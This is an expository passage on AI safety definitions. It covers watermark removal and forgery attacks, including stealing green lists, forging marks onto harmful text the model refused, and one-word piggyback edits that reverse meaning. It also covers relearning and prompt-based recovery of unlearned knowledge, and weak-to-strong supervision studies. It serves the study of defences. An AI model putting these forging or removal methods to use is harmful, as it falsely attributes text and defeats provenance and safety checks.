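Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the quality, from 0 to 1, of a text *y* as an answer to the prompt *x*. Suppose an attacker can judge *Q*, at least up to the quality of the model's own answers. Suppose also that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other. Then for any watermark, even one with a secret key, an efficient attacker can turn a marked answer *y* into an answer *y′* that is very probably unmarked, with *Q*(*x*, *y′*) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*).

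The proof depends on the low false-alarm rate that makes a watermark useful. If the detector rarely flags text by people who don't have the key, then marked texts can be only a small fraction of good answers. An attacker who keeps making random changes to a marked text, rejecting any that lower its quality, will almost certainly reach an unmarked one after enough changes.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of *y*. A student who cheats needs an essay that would earn the same grade, and it can be a different essay. This is another difference from the formal problem, and it also weakens Huang and colleagues' improved definition, because even a limit on how much the meaning can change restricts the student more than the teacher's grading does.

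Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on text from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each rewritten text with the original, scoring +1 for a strong preference for the rewrite, −1 for a strong preference for the original and 0 otherwise.

| Watermark | Average *z* before | Average *z* after | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the previous word | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
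| Unigram, with a fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three averages fell below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector wrongly flags 5% of human text, so even that threshold, far more lenient than *z* > 4, would often have missed these texts. The quality scores show a slight loss, although under the theorem there should be none. The scores also cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, and they use GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for human judgment.

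Both premises can be challenged. Zhang and colleagues defend the first by arguing that checking quality is easier than producing it, so the marked model could itself judge quality. That is plausible for a school essay but less so for a specialist report, where one altered word could introduce an error. The second fails if the good answers form separate groups that no series of small changes connects. But watermarking also requires many good answers to choose from. In the extreme case, where a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker has no other good answer to switch to, but the developer cannot mark the text either.

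Better models probably help the attacker, because they judge quality more accurately and can follow more complicated prompts. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who adds so many conditions to a request that only one good answer remains, which would leave the model no freedom to watermark it. They note that the models of 2023 couldn't follow that many conditions.

### Catching people who don't hide

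Defenders of watermarks largely accept this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues agree that a motivated attacker can break their watermark, but argue that most machine text was undetectable by default before watermarks, whereas now "active effort is required to make the text undetectable". Many people who use a language model don't make that effort. They paste its answer into a document and change a few words, which fits quite well with the detection guarantees' assumption of limited edits.

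Zhang and colleagues also list uses for weak watermarks. A developer can use them to keep machine-generated text out of the next model's training data, because most people who generate such text have no reason to hide it. Watermarks can also make cheating and misinformation more expensive or less convenient, and they can help trace where a text came from.

The formal problem is worth solving to catch careless use, which requires watermarks that survive a limited number of edits. A watermark that vanished when somebody corrected a few words would catch almost nobody. The evidence is much less favourable for deliberate concealment, which was the original concern. A watermark may still be detectable in a long essay that a person has reworded by hand, but a model trained to remove watermarks can defeat at least some schemes at any length that researchers have tried.

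How long the group of careless users stays large depends on how easy it becomes to remove a watermark. Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026, citing the news site Decrypt, that open-source projects to bypass the marks were already appearing. Running an essay through a program takes much less effort than rewriting it by hand. Banning removal in the terms of service may discourage some users, but a provider would struggle to enforce the ban on text that no longer carries a mark.

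Access to the detector also matters. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a small untrained model removed the watermark in 32% of cases with one attempt, and at least one of twenty attempts worked in 89% of cases. Someone without a detector can't tell which attempt worked. According to the law firm PLMJ, the European code limits watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it classifies this as one of the less reliable kinds of detection. The restriction may also slow people trying to remove watermarks, but it keeps the detector from many of the teachers, editors and readers who might want to use it.

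The value of detection also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a false accusation in a classroom is serious, while catching a cheat does little for anyone's learning. A social media platform can tolerate more errors if the watermark is one of several signals it uses to find spam. But spammers have more to gain from a removal tool than most students do, and short posts give the detector little text to analyze.

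## Text watermarks: forged marks and false attribution

People may paraphrase a watermarked text to hide that a model wrote it, but someone might instead forge a company's watermark on text that its model never wrote. Researchers call this *spoofing*. A racist article with a forged watermark would make the company look responsible. If the mark also encodes a customer's identity, as some schemes allow, the customer would look responsible too. The possibility of spoofing also helps guilty users, because they can dismiss a genuine mark as a forgery.

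The low false-alarm rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it applies to people who write without knowing the green lists, and a forger sets out to learn them. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, call the usual guarantee *soundness* and point out that it assumes a much weaker attacker than the guarantees about removal do. The removal guarantees allow the attacker to query the model and consult the detector, while soundness assumes a forger who can do neither and has never seen a watermarked text.

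Lin and colleagues think this assumption suited the original purpose of telling machine text from honest human writing. For instance, a company that removes its own model's output from its training data loses little if it also discards a few human texts. The assumption fails once people treat the watermark as proof of who wrote something. It may weaken even for honest writers, who may pick up some word patterns from reading a lot of watermarked text.

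### Stealing the watermark

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues forged a watermark by querying a small model and then writing a text by hand. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) automated the attack. In outline, the attacker collected text from a watermarked model and compared it with text from an ordinary one. Words that were unusually common in the watermarked text after certain other words were probably green there. The attacker then made a separate model favour those words as it wrote. The attacker had no access to the key, the detector or any unmarked text from the watermarked model.

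The attack mainly targeted a version of the green-list scheme that earlier researchers had considered safe. It used 30,000 responses from the watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time, though about 10,000 worked nearly as well. After collecting the responses, the attacker could forge any number of texts without querying the model again.

Jovanović and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag one honest text in 1,000. Over 80% of the forger's texts passed as watermarked and were also rated good enough by GPT-4. The guaranteed error rate of 0.1% was correct for honest writers, but the watermark's owner could not use it to estimate how often forgeries would pass.

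The forger could also mark text that the target would have refused to write. In one test, the watermarked model refused every harmful request, while the attacker's model refused only 4%. The attacker learned the mark from harmless answers, then put it on harmful ones with an 87% success rate.

Knowing which words are green also makes it easier to avoid them. With the stolen rules, a paraphrasing program's success rate at removing the mark from long texts rose from almost zero to more than 80%. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* gave overall success rates of roughly 80% for forging and 85% for removal. Jovanović still told the magazine that watermarks were the most promising way to detect AI text.

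In early 2024, the team knew of no company that had deployed a text watermark. Google and Anthropic have since deployed them, and the type they chose seems much harder to forge in this way. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) tested up to three kinds of forger on two small open models.

| Watermark | Forged texts that passed as watermarked |
|---|---|
| SynthID, the type Google and Anthropic use | 5–9% |
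| Green list that depends on the previous four tokens | 5–7% |
| Green list that depends on the previous token | 55–94% |
| Unigram, with one fixed green list | 89–100% |

About 5% of the control texts for SynthID also passed, so the forgers achieved almost nothing against it. A forger has many more rules to learn when a mark depends on several previous tokens. Such a mark is also easier to remove, because changing one word disturbs the lists for several words after it. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, an ordinary paraphraser succeeded about 80% of the time in removing a mark that depended on three previous tokens, and at most about 30% of the time in removing the others.

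The attack also forged that three-token mark 54% to 77% of the time. The low rates for SynthID may therefore be partly due to the particular forgers and settings. Success rates also depend on whether poorly written forgeries count as successes. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, 98–100% of one forger's texts passed the detector, but only 47–64% both passed and met a quality standard.

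### Why a robust mark helps the forger

A forger who can edit a genuine text doesn't need to learn any rules. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call this *piggyback spoofing* and trace it to the definition of robustness. A watermark is robust if, for any marked text *x* that the detector flags,

Pr[detector misses *x′*] < δ for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε,

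where *d* counts edits, ε is the number allowed and δ is a small probability. The word "every" includes edits that reverse the meaning. Suppose a model writes the first of these sentences in a leaflet and somebody changes it to the second:

- Never take these tablets with alcohol.
- Always take these tablets with alcohol.

If the leaflet has a *z*-score of 8.2, like the earlier 200-token example, replacing one token lowers the score to 7.8 at worst, still far above the threshold of 4. The detector counts green tokens without regard to meaning, so it treats this edit like a spelling correction. A watermark designed to survive spelling corrections will therefore survive this edit too.

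Pang and colleagues tested this at scale by asking GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each watermarked text so that it became inaccurate or said the opposite. The detector still flagged 94% of the results. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and had inaccurate or opposite content. In another test, they inserted offensive words at random positions. For half the texts, they could insert more than a fifth of the text's original length and the detector would still flag it. The more robust the watermark, the more they could insert.

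A piggybacking forger has less freedom than one who has stolen the watermark's rules, because the forgery must stay close to text the model wrote. But the forger needs only one query to start, and changing a single word may be enough to produce a false medical warning or an invented date. Pang and colleagues advise against using a robust watermark alone as proof that content is authentic.

Paraphrasing can change much of a text's wording without changing its meaning, and piggybacking can reverse the meaning with a tiny edit. The amount of changed wording is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, and pixel distance had the same two faults as a measure of what a picture shows.

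One response is to tie the watermark to a text's meaning instead of its wording. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) explains that early attempts did little against piggybacking because the models they used to represent meaning often failed to detect a small edit that reversed it. An and colleagues (2025) therefore trained such a model to respond to edits that distort meaning but not to harmless ones, which improved the balance between robustness and security.

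*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) argues that any single watermark still faces the conflict, and puts two in the same text: a robust one that shows where the text came from, and a fragile one that breaks when somebody edits the text. If only the robust watermark is present, the text has probably changed since the model wrote it. This would have exposed the altered leaflet, but a fragile watermark can't by itself distinguish a reversed warning from a corrected typing error, so somebody would still have to find out what had changed.

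### Tests that reveal learned forgeries

A forger who has learned the rules from examples knows only part of them. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, used this gap to separate forged marks from genuine ones. The forger has a good idea which words are green where a sequence of words was common in the examples, but has to guess where it was rare or absent. Green words in a forgery therefore tend to fall in sequences that were common in the examples. The real watermarking system has every list of green words, so its marks don't show this bias.

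The test measures the correlation *S* between whether each token is green and how common its sequence is in ordinary text. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because the watermark has little effect on stock phrases, where the model has hardly any choice of words. To allow for this, the owner gives the model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, lets it write its own continuation and calculates the same correlation, *S′*, for that. In simplified form, the score is

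*Z* = (*S* − *S′*) / √(1/*T* + 1/*T′*),

where *T* and *T′* are the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the correlations differ by 0.08. With 3,000 tokens in each text, *Z* is about 3.1, which would be strong evidence of forgery. With 500 tokens it is about 1.3, which could easily be chance.

When Gloaguen and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forged, it caught more than 90% of forgeries at 3,000 tokens in every setting they tried, but between 16% and 62% at 500 tokens. The forgeries in the stealing experiments averaged about 450 tokens. A single forged post would therefore often escape detection, though the watermark's owner could combine several texts from the same source to reach the necessary length.

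Gloaguen and colleagues don't guarantee how many forgeries the test will catch, and they expect that a forger who adapts while learning the lists might avoid leaving this trace. The test also isn't meant for piggybacked texts, where nearly every word is genuine. It requires the secret key, so in a dispute the company accused of writing the text would itself check whether the text was forged. Outsiders would have to trust the company's result or find an independent party to hold the key.

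*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes that the provider switch at random between several keys. As *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) explains, a genuine text then matches only one key, while a forger who learned from texts marked with different keys produces text that matches several. But Pang and colleagues had already shown that using more keys makes a watermark easier to remove, so this defence also strengthens protection against forgery while weakening protection against removal.

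### A definition that includes the forger

Lin and colleagues changed the definition itself. Their attacker may collect as many watermarked responses as they like and use the detector, and in one version even holds the key for checking marks. Let Φ be a rule that decides whether a text *t* is close to some part of a response *y*. A watermark is robust and unforgeable if, except with negligible probability, no attacker with realistic computing power can produce a *t* that violates

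detector accepts *t* ⇔ Φ(*t*, *y*) = 1 for some response *y* that the attacker received.

Under this condition, text carries the mark if and only if it is close to a real response. This gives both robustness, because text close to a real response still carries the mark, and *unforgeability*, because no other text does. The two properties no longer conflict because they use the same boundary for what counts as close.

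Earlier cryptographic schemes had drawn the boundary too tightly. They relied on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that match one exact text. Changing a single bit of the signed text made the signature invalid, as *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) pointed out in calling for a signature that could tolerate small changes. Lin and colleagues built one, and use it as follows:

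1. The model writes a block of text in the normal way.
2. The system computes a short summary of the block that can later show whether another block is close to it, and signs the summary.
3. It hides the signature in the model's choice of words for the next block.
4. It signs that block too, and continues to the end.

The detector extracts each signature and checks it against the preceding block. To attach a mark to an unrelated text, a forger would have to fake a signature or find a dissimilar block that the summary wrongly treats as similar. Lin and colleagues prove that both are infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

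The altered leaflet is not a forgery under this definition, because replacing "never" with "always" leaves the text close to what the model wrote. For such cases they add *recoverability*, which means the detector can also reconstruct the original passage. A reader who sees both versions can tell that somebody reversed the warning. They explain that they added it because no single rule for closeness seems likely to settle every question of attribution. A teacher, for instance, could compare a student's essay with the recovered text and decide whether the student had used the model in a permitted way.

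The construction has several limits:

- Closeness allows only substitutions, and every block in the accepted stretch must be close to its original. An inserted word shifts what follows out of position, and a paraphrase can change almost everything.
- Existing ways to hide the signature need text in which the model has plenty of choice, and the text must be long enough to hold at least two blocks. Without enough choice, the mark may not survive edits, though the protection against forgery remains.
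- That protection doesn't extend to the last block, which has no later block to hold its signature.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of distance may miss many removal attacks, but expect that it can be extended to cover insertions and deletions. Letting anyone check for a watermark is harder. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Fairoze and colleagues showed in 2025 that a robust, unforgeable, publicly checkable mark is possible in principle, but impractical until hidden messages can survive more errors.

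Even a perfect version would show only whether a text is close to something the model produced. The definition counts every response the attacker received as the model's output, including one in which the model translated or repeated the attacker's own words. Someone who got a model to copy out a defamatory paragraph would have a genuine watermark on it without forging anything. The model's owner could recover the response, but would need a record of the request to show whose idea it was.

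Of the formal problems so far, this is the clearest case of researchers extending a definition after attacks showed what it lacked. Most papers on small image perturbations kept the same rules for the attacker and tried to raise the score. The stealing attack showed that the false-alarm guarantee didn't cover forgers, and Lin and colleagues extended the definition to give forgers the same access that removal attackers already had. Piggybacking exposed a different weakness, the use of wording as a stand-in for meaning, which remains in the new definition. Recoverability makes this weakness less harmful by giving a person the evidence to judge meaning, which the formula can't measure.

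## Machine unlearning: matching a model that never saw the data

Researchers in machine unlearning applied an exact definition to a new concern that it didn't fit, whereas Lin and colleagues changed a definition to fit its concern better.

The original concern was privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but a model trained on the record may have memorized it. Deleting the model would also discard what it learned from thousands of other people. The company could instead train a new model without the record. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but for a large model it is usually too expensive to do for every request. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains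 that researchers began looking for cheaper procedures with the same result.

### The exact definition and the approximate one

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, turned "the same result" into a definition. Let *D* be a dataset without Anna's record and *D′* the same dataset with it. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the program reads the data, so the same dataset can produce many different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. If *A* is the training procedure and *U* is the procedure that removes Anna's record, *U* succeeds when

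*U*(*A*(*D′*)) has the same distribution as *A*(*D*).

After training and unlearning, every possible model must be exactly as likely as if the company had never had the record. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect a model, doesn't meet this requirement because each record still has some effect.

An approximate version allows small differences. In the form that *The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives, every set *S* of possible models must satisfy

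e^(−ε) × (Pr[retrained model in *S*] − δ) ≤ Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ.

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, this is the exact definition. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and a model retrained without Anna's photographs would have a 10% chance of recognizing her. The unlearned model's chance must then be between about 9% and 11%.

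The protection this gives depends heavily on ε, and a certificate with a large ε guarantees very little. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives a limit on how well anyone can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. If the two kinds are equally common and δ is 0, any test is right at most 52.5% of the time when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

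### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues also found a way to meet the exact definition without retraining everything:

1. Split the training data into separate shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data one slice at a time, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To classify something, let all the models vote.
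4. When Anna asks for deletion, remove her record, go back to the copy saved before its slice, and retrain that one model from there.

Neither the other models nor the saved copy were trained on Anna's record, so nothing in the final system depends on her record. The final system is compared with the same sharded system trained without her record. An ordinary single model might be more accurate than either.

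With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method handled eight deletions from a simple dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The gain is well below twentyfold partly because eight random deletions would affect about seven shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards.

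Accuracy falls more on harder tasks because each model learns from so little data. On ImageNet, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points. The method also has to be in place from the start, so, as Bogen and colleagues note, it can't be applied to an existing language model such as Llama 3 405B.

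### Why the weights can't prove deletion

Anna may want evidence that the company did what it promised. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that the finished model can't provide that evidence, because training can produce the same weights with or without her record.

A training step usually averages the weight changes computed from a small batch of records. Suppose Anna's record would raise some weight by 3 and another record would lower it by 1, so the step raises it by 1. Two different records with changes of 0 and 2 would have the same effect. A dishonest company could therefore leave its model unchanged, replace Anna's record in the training log with somebody else's, and claim it had never used hers. An auditor who reran the logged steps would get the expected weights. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*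 and carried it out on standard models and datasets, with a small error in each step.

A real network has far more than one weight to match. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that existing attacks match the weight changes only approximately, and that finding an exact match is difficult. A precise enough audit might therefore detect today's forgeries.

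Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. This rules out claiming success because a model's weights are close to those of a retrained one. Their conclusion is less of a problem for the definition of Bourtoule and colleagues, which is about the procedure, and they had already observed that models trained on different data needn't have different weights. But that definition assumes the company is honest, and outsiders need a way to check which procedure it ran. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs for this, with specific protection against two known ways of forging.

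### From personal records to dangerous knowledge

Researchers later proposed unlearning as a way to stop language models from helping people build weapons. Rando and colleagues found this task vague because knowledge of a topic isn't a list of records. Even if somebody could list the records, exact unlearning might not remove the danger.

Suppose a model's training data includes three documents about a club:

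- Document 1 states that the code to the club's safe is 1948.
- Document 2 states that the code is the year the club was founded.
- Document 3, a history of the club, states that it was founded in 1948.

The club asks the developer to remove document 1, and the developer retrains from scratch without it. This satisfies the definition exactly, with ε and δ both zero. But the retrained model can still infer the code from the other two documents.

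So the developer retrains without document 2 as well, and nothing in the training data now connects the safe with 1948. A thief who has seen document 2 can still type its contents into the prompt and ask for the code, and the model will work it out from the club's history. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the history, which is harmless and which other users may want.

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use the term *ununlearning* for restoring unlearned knowledge through the prompt. In their example, a model has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but still knows about cats, stripes and large animals. If a user defines a tiger in a sentence, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer can't delete the model's knowledge of stripes without also damaging what it knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even with exact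 unlearning, developers would need to filter what users type and what the model answers. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about school chemistry, from which a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules.

In practice, models also learn unwanted content from related material left in the training data. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World.

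*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods for removing a fact about family relationships together with the facts that imply it. If a model knows that Ben is Anna's brother and Carla is Anna's mother, it may be able to work out that Carla is Ben's mother. One method could remove a single target fact with little other damage, but none scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on both removing enough facts to block the deduction and keeping the remaining knowledge.

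Someone who can type in the missing knowledge may still need the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has found a recipe for a dangerous molecule but doesn't understand parts of it. A model that never saw the recipe could still explain those parts. The thief, however, hardly needs the model if working out the code is trivial.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust an existing model until it stops giving the unwanted answers, instead of retraining from scratch. Researchers usually check this by asking the model questions. *DUET* (2026), for example, reports that its method still worked when a prompt told the model to ignore previous instructions. This kind of test can't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

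Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can tell whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They applied an unlearning method to a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts gave no clue to the others, a model that answered correctly must have kept the knowledge.

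They tried three kinds of unlearning, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and retrained on 628 facts. Their *recovery rate* is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact, so unlearning had made most of that knowledge harder to access without removing it.

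The percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. A model that knew nothing would get 25% by guessing, which would be a recovery rate of 42%. At 88%, the model gets about 53% right, so it has recovered roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone than a high rate is that it remained, since a different attack might have succeeded.

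Some newer methods resist relearning better. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers train another model to imitate the unlearned one. The imitator resisted relearning much better than models that had only been unlearned, probably because it copies the first model's behaviour and is less likely to inherit knowledge that doesn't show in that behaviour. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model's accuracy on forgotten images rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after relearning on a fifth of the forgotten data. Both results come from the methods' inventors, and such results can change a lot when outsiders adapt their attacks, as happened with defences against jailbreaks.

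### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The strongest evidence of lasting removal comes from models that never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering their data for topics related to biological weapons. The stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version passed suspicious documents to a small classifier and used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

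Attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch without the filtered-out data, so these are the kind of models the original definition uses as its standard. The definition was therefore a good guide to making knowledge hard to restore, once they had chosen to remove a whole topic instead of particular documents. Their models were small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the biology test questions correctly. A more capable model might infer more from the data that the filter leaves in.

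Filtering didn't prevent ununlearning, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a search tool could put it there. The user then wouldn't need to know it already. No defence they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with retrieved text.

How much removing knowledge from a model matters for safety depends on how the developer releases it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter prompts and answers, and may not need to remove anything. If it publishes the weights, users can switch off any filter and retrain the model, so hiding knowledge offers little protection and removing it is much more valuable.

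### Deletion requests and the law

Defenders of the definition can reply that it was never meant to make models safe. Bourtoule and colleagues wrote it for the right to erasure. They declined to apply it to data that an attacker had planted in a training set, because repairing that damage does not require perfect forgetting. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their criticism.

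Bogen and colleagues criticize unlearning more broadly, but they accept that removing the data may be enough for some deletion requests. If Anna's complaint is that a company used her data without consent, retraining without the data resolves it. The model may still make inferences about her, but only from data that other people agreed to share. For this kind of request, a model that never saw the data is the right comparison. In the safe example, the developer would have met such a request as soon as document 1 was removed.

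Applying it still requires someone to decide which data are Anna's. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the company should delete family photographs that include her, or pictures of strangers with her in the background. Whether and how far Article 17 applies to trained models is also unsettled. In a 2019 case about search results, the EU's highest court required Google to hide links from users in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data, so the law sometimes requires suppression instead of removal.

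The reply is weaker if Anna's complaint is about what the model reveals. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without a person's records that still infers their health status by combining details in a prompt with what it learned from similar people. California's privacy regulators treat such an inference as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile, yet a model that makes the inference can still satisfy the definition of unlearning exactly.

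## Weak-to-strong supervision as a scored task for AI agents

Weak-to-strong supervision, like unlearning, uses an ideal model as its standard, in this case one trained on correct answers. In the situation that worries researchers, nobody could build that model because nobody would know the correct answers.

In that situation, people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers now train chatbots largely by having people rate answers and then reinforcing the kinds that get high ratings. This works if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But suppose a model writes a million lines of complicated code, and no rater can tell whether it is safe to run or does what the user asked. The raters would then give high ratings to code that looks right, and nobody knows how a model trained this way would behave.

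### A small model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a stand-in that researchers can study today. A small language model takes the place of the person, and a large one takes the place of the abler system. For each task, the group did the following:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
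2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They hoped the large model would do better than its teacher because it had already learned much of what it needed. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned something about whether the code follows the user's instructions. The teacher then only has to draw this knowledge out, and the large model may not copy all of the teacher's mistakes.

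Their score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

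Because PGR is a fraction, it does not show how large the gap is. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 62% and a student at 61.5%, PGR is also 0.75, although the student gained only 1.5 points. A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy would then change PGR by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the first example.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, a large student trained in the simplest way typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

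Results were much worse on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". A different method helped somewhat. It raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4 when combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

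### How the stand-in differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the supervision of future models that could make their results too optimistic. One is that a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If people label its training examples, it may learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting a small model's answers, so they had less opportunity to learn to copy its mistakes.

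The other difference is that the large models had probably seen people do similar tasks well, since their training text came from the internet and would have included simple science questions like those in the tests. No such text exists for abilities that no person has. For the largest models, a few examples in the prompt often brought out their knowledge about as well as training did, and Burns and colleagues suspected that earlier exposure to the tasks was part of the reason. In an experiment with image models, a student that had never seen any labels still did much better than its weak teacher, so exposure can't fully explain why students outperform their teachers.

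They also expected the mistakes to differ. A small model makes mistakes because it is small, while a person reviewing code too complicated to follow may make other kinds of mistakes, for example by trusting a confident explanation. A training method that corrects the first kind may not correct the second.

Another limit of PGR, whichever models are used, is that calculating it requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student. Burns and colleagues point out that these won't exist for tasks that people can't evaluate. Researchers can therefore measure a method's PGR only on tasks where users could have done without the method, and users have to trust that it will also work on other tasks.

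### Nine agents and one score

AI agents are well suited to tasks with a single automatic score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) describes how Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision at Anthropic. Two of the group, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the 2023 paper. The group calls each agent an *automated alignment researcher*, or AAR, because it proposes ideas, runs experiments and evaluates the results by itself.

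The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Both are open models, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers is better, this time with public data. The training examples came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 collections. The test used other examples from those collections and some from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

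Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace with the correct labels removed, and they could share findings on a forum and code through a common store. To test a method, an agent sent the method's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

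The comparison with the two researchers is imperfect. They were tuning methods that others had invented, so their 0.23 measures how well those methods work on this dataset, not what two people could have invented. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the existing methods.

Some choices about how to organize the agents strongly affected their results. In the main run, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached less than three times the researchers' score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also made the results worse, because it pushed agents into full training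 runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea on a small scale.

### One of the methods the agents found

One method, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which of two answers is better. Do this with several wordings and with the answers in both orders, and turn the replies into a probability.
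2. Estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of this kind. The estimate depends on how confident the teacher is, how strongly and consistently the student leans one way, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, and train the student on the result.
4. Use the trained student's predictions to improve the estimates, then repeat the process once more.

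Suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is

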